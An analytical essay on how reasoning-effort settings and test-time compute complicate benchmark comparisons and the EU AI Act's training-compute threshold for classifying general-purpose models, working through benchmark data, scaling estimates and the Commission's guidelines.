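Long reasoning can lead a model away from a correct first idea. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks to bring this out. Some were trivial counting questions with irrelevant details. One mentions an apple and an orange, adds a 61% probability that the fruit is a Red Delicious, and asks how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often such details distracted them. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but they tended to apply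 a memorised solution when a question resembled a famous problem. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some shifted from study time, a sensible predictor, to habits that had little to do with grades. The researchers looked for tasks with this effect, so their results don't establish how common it is.

In 2025, o3 at high effort scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests, while o3-pro scored 4.9% and cost nine times as much per task. The difference is about two tasks out of 120, so it could be due to chance, but o3-pro showed no clear improvement despite its higher price.

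Newer models still show declines, mostly small ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at the next level down on two coding benchmarks, Frontier-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, even though max cost more. Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of a third benchmark, FrontierCode, offered an explanation based on how FrontierCode grades. It penalises changes that the task did not require, and Opus 5 tends to tidy up the surrounding code at higher effort. In one case, it fixed a fault at low effort by changing a single character, but at "xhigh" it also rewrote 34 lines around the fault. Users might or might not want the extra changes, but they hardly show a loss of ability. Whether this explanation also applies to the other two benchmarks depends on how they grade.

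Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort, not max, on Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) originally gave max as the best level, but the company corrected it two days later. The largest reversal among the results here is on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra scored lower at "low" than at "none". The reversal disappeared in the harness that preserved the model's reasoning, where Astra scored 98.0% at "low" and 96.7% at "none", so the cause seems to be the interaction between the model and the harness. These cases all mean that a tester has to try several levels to find a model's best score, because the highest level may not produce it.

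### When is the setting large enough to change the verdict?

Suppose a regulator tests a candidate and a reference model at every available setting. The choice of which settings to compare can change the outcome only if the two models' score ranges overlap. If all the candidate's scores are below the reference model's, it falls short whichever settings the regulator compares, and if they are all above, it always passes.

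Published results seldom include full ranges for both models. A rougher check is to compare how much one model's score varies across settings with the gap between leading models on the same benchmark. All figures in the table are in points.

| Benchmark | Spread within one model | Gap between leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 42 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning to 32,000 tokens) | 7 (GPT-5 over Grok 4) |
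| ECI | 4.4 (same model and settings) | 3.8 (GPT-5 over Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 14 (GPT-6 Astra, low to max) | 3 (Claude Fable 5.1 over Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9 (Claude Opus 4.8, low to high) | 1.6 (GPT-6.2 over Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 45.2 (GPT-6 Astra, low to max) | 32.5 (GPT-6 Astra at max over Claude Opus 5 at high) |
| SRE-Bench | 12.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt to four) | 32.1 (GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt each) |

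In every row but the last, the range of one model's scores across settings is larger than the gap between two leading models. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because nobody is likely to propose testing a frontier model without any reasoning. But the gaps between leading models are often so narrow that the choice between two high settings also matters. GPT-6 Astra scores 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at both "high" and "xhigh", and 57 at "max". Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 61, 60 and 59 for July's three leading models, all at "max". If their scores change with effort as GPT-6 Astra's do, testing one at "high" and the others at "max" could change their order.

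The index also changes over time. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at max effort in July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 63 at the same level on 1 September. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index, 4 points above the figure Artificial Analysis now shows. These shifts are as large as the gaps between leading models. A regulator that compared a candidate's new score with a reference model's old one could get the wrong answer even if both models had used the same effort level.

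The setting matters less when one model is far ahead. On Zapier's AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Claude Opus 5 at its lowest effort passed more tasks than any competing model at its launch, according to i-SCOOP. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 had the top score on FrontierCode at medium effort. It scored 29.3% on that test, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and no more than 21.3% for the other models in its comparison. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol with four attempts scores 19 points below GPT-6 Astra with one.

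Models further from the frontier are also easier to classify on some benchmarks. In ARC Prize's results, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 score between 93.8% and 95.8%. If the DeepSeek model's score rose by as much as Opus 4.8's does from low to high effort, it would still be about 6 points below the lowest of the three.

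## Does training compute still indicate how capable a model is?

Training compute still distinguishes a large model from a much smaller one built in the same way, but it has become a weak guide to which models are at the frontier. Developers can now reach a given level of capability with less training compute by letting the finished model use more compute on each answer (test-time compute), adding reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text, and improving their training methods. Of these, only test-time compute makes a model's score depend on the setting used in the test, so it matters how much of the change comes from test-time compute.

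### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists, which is impossible for a test score. For a language model, the usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

because training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text. Training compute also predicted capability fairly well. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing spent on it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe these laws as the bedrock of compute thresholds, which they consider simple but imprecise.

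The relationship between training compute and capability is clearest within a family of similar models. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens each, so the largest took roughly 50 times as much compute as the smallest. Epoch AI gives them 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on the ECI, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

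Comparisons between families are less reliable. By the formula above, the largest Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared five months later, took less than a tenth of that, about 3.3 × 10^24, because it uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. Yet it scores 133.1, at least as high as the Llama model. The EU's compute presumption covers the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3. Neither is a reasoning model, so long chains of reasoning cannot explain the difference.

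The laws also relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced capabilities, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Caputo saw signs in early 2025 that scaling up pretraining was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to reasoning instead.

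### Better training methods

The gap between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly reflects general algorithmic progress, such as better data, more efficient model designs and better training procedures. (DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the output of an early reasoning model, so reinforcement learning contributed indirectly.)

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could still have used more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

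The disclosure matters most for laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, such as California's SB 53. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so a model can fall well short of 10^26 and still exceed it. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more Claude models than 10^26 does. The disclosure shows that developers need less compute than outsiders had assumed, but it does not show that any frontier Claude model falls outside the EU presumption.

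OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss are also evidence of better methods. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times as fast.

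More compute alone could hardly have caused that acceleration. Under a simple scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion, so a fall seven times as fast requires about seven times as many tenfold increases a year. Pretraining compute across the industry grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. To produce the new rate without better methods or data, it would have to grow by a factor of 5^7, or about 78,000, each year. However, OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so some of the fall could come from training data that resembles that code more closely.

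### Reinforcement learning

Training compute is an input to training and loss is a result, so two developers can use the same compute and end up with different losses if one has better methods. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not affect the reported loss, because developers measure loss on the pretrained model. Developers may therefore use very different amounts of training compute to produce models with the same loss.

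Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on the company's internal version of the ECI. The table gives the figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed news account of his post. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
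| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 evidently started from pretrained models of similar quality, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

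*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of test-time compute, because o3 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4o does not. The comparison also does not show that o3 took little compute to train, since OpenAI may have used a great deal of it on reinforcement learning.

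Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its extended reasoning off. On Epoch AI's version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 136.2 without extended reasoning and 139.2 with the highest reasoning limit. About two thirds of the gain remains without extended reasoning, and the other third comes from test-time compute. This split is approximate because a model with reasoning turned off can still write some intermediate steps in its answer.

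DeepSeek's models support a similar conclusion. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3's pretrained weights, scores 139.7, which is 6.6 points more than V3. In March 2025 DeepSeek released a new version of V3 with the same pretrained weights and better post-training. This version is not a reasoning model, but it scores 137.1, which is 4 points more than the original V3.

DeepSeek reported that R1's extra training took about 147,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time, which is about 5% of the 2.79 million hours used for V3. At the rate scores rose with training compute within the Llama 3.1 family, a 6.6-point gain would require nearly seven times as much training compute. Reinforcement learning counts towards the law's compute threshold, but a FLOP used for it can add far more capability than one used for pretraining.

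### The trend at the frontier

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did so between March 2023 and February 2025. If the slower trend had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5.

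The line for reasoning models is steeper, and it already lay nearly 5 points above the other line in September 2024. A single change from short answers to long ones could explain that initial gap, but not a steeper rise that continues for almost two years. Something must have kept improving, whether the amount of reasoning, the reinforcement learning or other methods.

The trend does not show which of these mattered most. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its faster line includes all the progress since then. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

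### How much training compute can test-time compute replace?

Researchers often express the value of a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives a gain of ten for reasoning models on the benchmarks GPQA (science questions), MATH and the mock AIME. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds. The analysis does not necessarily represent MIRI's position.

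At that rate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP performs like a non-reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would apply only to the non-reasoning model, even though the two are equally capable.

The factor of ten compares models that have had reinforcement learning for reasoning with models that have not, so it includes the benefit of that training as well as that of test-time compute. The three benchmarks also suit step-by-step reasoning.

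On the ECI, a broader index, extended reasoning adds 4.4 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, but the equivalent increase in training compute is less certain because it depends on which family of models is used for comparison. A tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 15 points among the Llama 2 models, 8 among the Llama 3.1 models and 4 between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The 4.4 points are therefore equivalent to between two and twelve times as much training compute. Some of this range is due to the wide margins of error in the smaller models' scores.

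Other estimates try to isolate the extra computing at test time. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made an influential one for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The table compares it with later figures.

| Estimate | Extra test-time compute | Training compute it replaces | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times | general |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times | general |
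| Pistillo and Villalobos | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | mathematics and coding |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 14 times as many tokens | about 10 times | GPQA Diamond |

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord condenses the 2023 estimate into a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Multiplying a model's test-time compute by m improves its performance as much as multiplying its training compute by m^0.7. By this rule, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would need about ten times its normal test-time compute to match a model at the EU threshold, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

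To apply Pistillo and Villalobos's rates to a modern reasoning model, a regulator would first have to decide how long an ordinary answer is. The rates are measured from a "compute-optimal" level, which Pistillo and Villalobos derive from the size of the model. If a developer divides a training budget of 10^24 FLOP in the standard way, with about 20 training tokens per weight, the model has about 90 billion weights and uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute-optimal level for a whole request at around 10^11 FLOP, which is less than the model uses to generate one token. A 1,000-token answer therefore uses more than a thousand times that level, and a 100,000-token answer is far outside the range in which they expect most tasks to benefit.

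Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group's best performers needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, and models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the second figure is about 14 times the first, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

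Token counts also overstate how much more compute a smaller model uses to answer, because it needs less compute per token than a larger one. If the models in the lower group have about a third as many weights, as the standard split of training compute between model size and data implies, 14 times as many tokens take only four or five times as much compute. However, the models also differ in age and design, so the comparison shows a correlation rather than a controlled trade-off.

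### Small models that catch up

Some small models reach the level of much larger ones with enough test-time compute. In recursive self-aggregation, a model writes a pool of answers, then repeatedly combines small groups of them into better answers. The 2025 paper that introduced the method reports that it made Alibaba's Qwen3-4B competitive with DeepSeek-R1 and with OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, on tests that included mathematics and programming.

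Qwen3-4B has 4 billion weights, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 and less than a tenth of the EU threshold. This figure leaves out the training of the larger models whose output Alibaba also used to train its small ones. The small model had caught up with R1 and o3-mini, but those were about eight months old and no longer at the frontier. They score 139.7 and 141.5 on the ECI, and GPT-5 had already reached 150 when the paper appeared.

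DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer. DeepSeek built it on V3's pretrained weights, so the bulk of its training compute is also well below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek also released a variant that reasons for longer, and reported that it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then only weeks old, at reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 typically needs more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro to produce output of the same quality. It also acknowledged that V3.2 knows less about the world, which it attributes to having used less training compute. On the ECI, which covers more than reasoning, the standard V3.2 scores 146.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1.

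Both cases suggest that test-time compute can make up for a smaller amount of training compute on reasoning tasks, but less so across the wide range of tasks that the Act uses to define general-purpose models.

### Does test-time compute undermine compute thresholds?

Ord argues that a model below a training-compute threshold can still be as dangerous as the models above it. Thresholds are meant to separate the few potentially dangerous models from the many harmless ones, which works only if a model below the threshold cannot perform like one above it. But users can raise a model's performance by using more test-time compute, and OpenAI's o3 showed that they can increase that compute enormously. They don't need to do so for every task, because a few important ones may be enough to cause harm.

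Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose test-time compute is multiplied by 10,000. He estimates that it would match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. His rule of thumb gives about 6 × 10^26, and the range of exponents behind it (0.5 to 1) gives 10^26 to 10^28. Even the lowest figure is ten times the EU threshold.

The main objection, which Ord himself raises, is that many methods reach a plateau. A model that stops improving at 100 times its usual test-time compute gains nothing from the remaining factor of 100. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, returns diminished in every half-year period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that thresholds remain useful, though they should allow for some gain from test-time compute.

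But the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. His data also come from benchmarks such as AIME and GPQA, whereas agents were still improving at 100 million tokens on the long cyber exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The plateau limits what Ord's example can show about a particular model, but we can't assume that future models will plateau at the same number of tokens.

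Larger models may also gain more from the same extra reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller model's. The larger model uses about 40% more weights for each token, so its score rose closer to 3.6 times as much per FLOP. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more on harder tasks, but two models are too few to establish this.

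This reply is particularly relevant to the EU, because the Act decides whether a model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with other models. Ord's argument is about danger, which doesn't depend on how good other models are. A small model could catch up with a reference model by using 100 times as much test-time compute. But if the reference model would improve just as much with the same increase, the small model still trails it at equal effort.

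Another objection is that extra test-time compute costs money with every answer. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore expect that avoiding a threshold this way could be uneconomical. The expense should discourage a company that serves millions of customers, but not an attacker with one valuable target, which is the case that worries Ord.

The cost is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that running the Artificial Analysis index at a given level of performance becomes about 73 times cheaper each year, or 27 times by a method that leaves out an outlier. Even at the lower rate, something that costs 1,000 times too much today would be affordable in about two years. But part of the decline comes from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running any one model falls more slowly.

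A training-compute threshold can be useful as a first filter even if it misses some models. Pistillo and Villalobos defend it as an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out models that need closer attention. Under the EU's version, a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. These corrections work only if someone examines the models that the filter misses, but hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission can hardly test them all at high reasoning settings.

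The replies weaken Ord's numerical example more than his conclusion. Test-time compute probably can't make any model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^27 FLOP at everything. But the EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, only ten times higher than 10^24, and on reasoning tasks a gain equivalent to ten times more training compute is realistic.

### From longer answers back into training

Ord also describes how test-time compute can make training more efficient. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its network could suggest a move immediately, but the program played better when it searched through thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself using this search, then trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network could find stronger moves without searching, and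 DeepMind then repeated the process with it.

A language model developer can do something similar by having a model reason at length, keeping the best answers and training the next model on them. The new model then gives better answers at every reasoning setting, including the lowest. Ruiloba Portilla considers this more worrying for thresholds than longer answers from a finished model, although his evidence is indirect. Such training data is becoming cheaper to produce. Developers also train smaller models on more text than the standard split of compute between model size and data would suggest, and model size relative to that standard is halving about every 15 months. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps with this kind of training but also has ordinary commercial benefits.

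### How much does test-time compute explain?

Between June 2024 and June 2026, the best ECI score rose from 130 to 162.5. Turning on extended reasoning adds 3.0 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's "pro" versions, which do more work on each answer, add a little more:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
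| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The sum of the largest gain of each kind is 7.4 points, less than a quarter of the 32.5-point rise. The margins of error for the standard and pro versions overlap, but the gains have grown since 2025.

Newer models may also depend more on reasoning. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed for quick replies, scores 143.6, 15 points less than GPT-5.5. If the two had the same training and differed only in how much they reason, test-time compute would explain about half of the progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5. They probably differ in other ways too, so half is best treated as an upper limit.

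If test-time compute accounts for between a quarter and a half of progress, most progress comes from training, including reinforcement learning, better methods and larger training runs. Test-time compute's share is higher on competition mathematics and lower on tests of knowledge.

Lawmakers could in principle account for reinforcement learning and better methods by lowering the compute threshold in the EU test, because both improve a model at every setting. But with test-time compute, the same model gets different scores at different settings while its training compute stays the same, and no compute threshold can determine which score should count.

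## What do the AI Act and its guidance say about settings?

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidance on classification specifies a setting for comparing a candidate with a reference model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers test-time compute, but only for models that already count as having systemic risk. To work out which of its scores matters, a provider has to rely on more general wording, which allows several answers.

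### "Capabilities" in Article 3(64)

A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. "Capabilities" could mean what a model can do under favourable conditions, or what it does as supplied to customers.

Ordinary usage favours the first reading, since a model that solves a problem only at maximum effort can still solve it. Recital 111 refers to a "full range of capabilities" that may become clearer only after release, which implies that a model can have capabilities nobody has yet brought out. Article 3(63) also defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

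The second reading also has some support. According to the European Commission's text of Recital 111, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities could take into account how the provider will place the model on the market and how many users it may affect. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to a significant impact on the EU market, and a setting that nobody can buy has little impact on that market. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

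In practice the two readings differ less than they seem to, because most providers let customers choose the effort level, which makes the maximum part of what they supply. The second reading mainly excludes budgets larger than any on sale, such as the 1,024 attempts per puzzle in the o3 test of December 2024. Even that exclusion is doubtful, because a customer can send the same puzzle 1,024 times and choose among the answers. A provider that wants only its default setting to count would need a third reading, in which "capabilities" means what the model usually does, and the wording gives that reading little support.

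### "Recorded"

The word "recorded" applies only to the reference models. Read literally, the Act compares what the candidate can do with what someone has measured in the reference models. "Recorded" could cover any published score, or only a score that a tester obtained under known conditions.

If any published score counts, the bar can be too low or too high. Anthropic's comparison table showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort on one coding benchmark. If that were the only published result for the leading model, a candidate at maximum effort could match it without being equally capable. Conversely, a provider could point to a score from an extremely expensive run to argue that its own model falls short of the frontier.

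Article 51(1)(a) supports the stricter reading because it requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". A comparison is hardly appropriate if the tester does not know how much compute either model used. However, the phrase describes how to evaluate the candidate and applies to the reference model only by implication. The stricter reading would also leave fewer usable records, since providers do not always publish their settings.

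The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) help to identify which models can serve as reference models for the frontier. They quote Article 3(63), which excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI had not released the o3 preview when ARC Prize tested it, so its score arguably did not come from a general-purpose model in the legal sense. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Some unreleased models could therefore serve as reference models.

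Under the guidelines, when a provider contests the compute presumption, the Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A record that a rival sets a year later does not affect that assessment.

### Annex XIII

Annex XIII sets out seven criteria for the Commission to use when designating individual models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces them all. Point (c) covers compute, but only for training. Test-time compute could be considered under point (e), which covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to.

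The Act does not define autonomy, but a model that works alone for longer normally uses more test-time compute. A low token limit can therefore hide how much the model can do without supervision, as in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber exercises. Using tools also normally increases test-time compute, because each search or program run gives the model new material to reason about.

"Scalability" is more ambiguous. It could mean that a model's results improve with more computing, in which case a curve of scores against test-time compute would be direct evidence, or that many copies of the model can run at once. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the word mainly in the second sense, giving the examples of "high-volume data processing, rapid inference, or parallelisation". But the Code does not govern how to read Annex XIII, and point (e)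 places the word among evaluations of capability, which fits the first sense.

The European Commission says in its published answers on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary. Point (e) therefore gives the Commission a good basis for considering results at high settings but does not require it to do so.

The setting matters less if the case for designating a model is based on its reach. Under point (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the other criteria, but it could designate a widely used model for its impact even if the model scored below the frontier at every effort level.

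### One model at every effort level

The July 2025 guidelines set out the interpretation of the Act on which the Commission will base its enforcement. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to develop it afterwards belongs to the same model. DeepSeek-V3, its March 2025 update and DeepSeek-R1 share the same pretrained weights, so they count as one model despite their different scores. Since further training does not create a new model, changing the effort level is unlikely to do so, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

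The classification therefore covers all the settings together, and a provider cannot argue that its model has systemic risk at "max" but is a different, ordinary model at "low". But paragraph 23 does not determine which setting's score decides the classification. The Commission wrote it mainly to explain how long duties such as documentation and risk assessment last.

### What a provider must show

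Under paragraph 35, a provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities should submit the information it has about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to supply anything else that may affect capabilities, such as the model's architecture, size, training techniques, "expected tool use, and expected context length". Paragraph 35 lists neither reasoning effort nor a test-time budget.

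Context length comes closest to covering test-time compute. It limits how much a model can write in one continuous chain of reasoning, but not how many separate attempts it makes or how often an agent can summarise its work and carry on, so two runs with the same context length can use very different amounts of compute.

The omission matters especially for forecasts. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, when it can only predict the scores, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. A forecast for a reasoning model means little without a stated test-time budget, because extended reasoning alone can more than double a score, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the mock AIME.

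The Commission can still ask for the setting, because the list is open-ended. The provider bears the burden of producing evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, so the Commission could reject a benchmark table without settings as insufficiently substantiated.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again when there is a substantial change in the facts behind the decision. For example, a provider might succeed with scores at medium effort and later introduce a mode that makes many attempts at each task. If the decision relied on the medium setting, the provider could have to notify the Commission again. The provider could more easily claim that nothing relevant had changed if the file never mentioned a setting.

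### Strong models below the compute threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can have high-impact capabilities, but its provider does not have to notify the Commission. According to footnote 6, only compute triggers that duty until the Commission adopts a delegated act with other criteria. A provider must notify if its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or if it makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

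Paragraph 27 nevertheless states that the extra duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities. Under the two passages together, the provider of a smaller model that matched the frontier at its highest effort level would have to assess systemic risks but would not have to tell the Commission that the model exists. Whether the duties apply would depend on the effort level used to judge the model, which the guidelines do not specify.

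The longer-reasoning variant of DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek says matched Gemini 3 Pro at reasoning, shows how this could happen. The Commission would probably have to designate such a model to settle its status. After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties apply from the date the Commission informs the provider.

### Which compute counts towards 10^25?

Developers also run models to produce training data, so some of the compute used to generate answers counts as training compute. The annex to the guidelines sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and leave out.

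| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Updating the weights in reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Writing the answers used in reinforcement learning | Not named, but yes under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a reward model, or the parent model in distillation | No |
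| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

The annex does not mention rollouts, the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning, but they fall under the general rule because the training depends on them. The treatment of synthetic data supports this reading. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

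A provider could easily miss the rollouts in its compute estimate. The usual formula in the guidelines, 6 × parameters × training tokens, covers the training passes but not generating the answers. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the rollouts add a third to the compute for this stage if the provider trains on every token. If it keeps only one answer in ten, generation takes about 20 FLOP per parameter for each token it trains on, compared with 6 for the training itself. The guidelines' other method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, speed and utilisation, counts the rollouts if the provider includes the chips that generate them.

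In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of another, the parent. The compute for training the parent does not count towards the new model's total, but the compute for generating non-public data with it does. If a parent with 100 billion weights generates ten million answers of 100,000 tokens each, this takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the simple formula, or 2% of the 10^25 threshold. A developer can thus transfer the benefit of a lot of test-time compute to a new model without coming close to the threshold.

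The general rule is for measuring computation "used for training", which Recital 111 limits to activities intended to enhance the model before deployment. It therefore does not seem to cover the compute spent on users' requests, even though that compute also contributes to what a model achieves. But if the provider later trains a model on its saved answers to users, the rule on non-public synthetic data would seem to apply to the compute that produced those answers.

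### Where does the model end and the system begin?

High-impact capabilities belong to a model, but people usually test and use models inside larger products. According to Recital 97, a model needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become an AI system. The more a setting relies on such components, the harder it is to attribute the resulting score to the model.

Producing a single long chain of reasoning is clearly a capability of the model rather than of a system built around it. The same weights produce every token, and the effort level is part of the input. Software has to run the model repeatedly and stop it at the token limit, but short answers need this software too. If using it meant that the capability belonged to a system, no language model would have any capabilities of its own.

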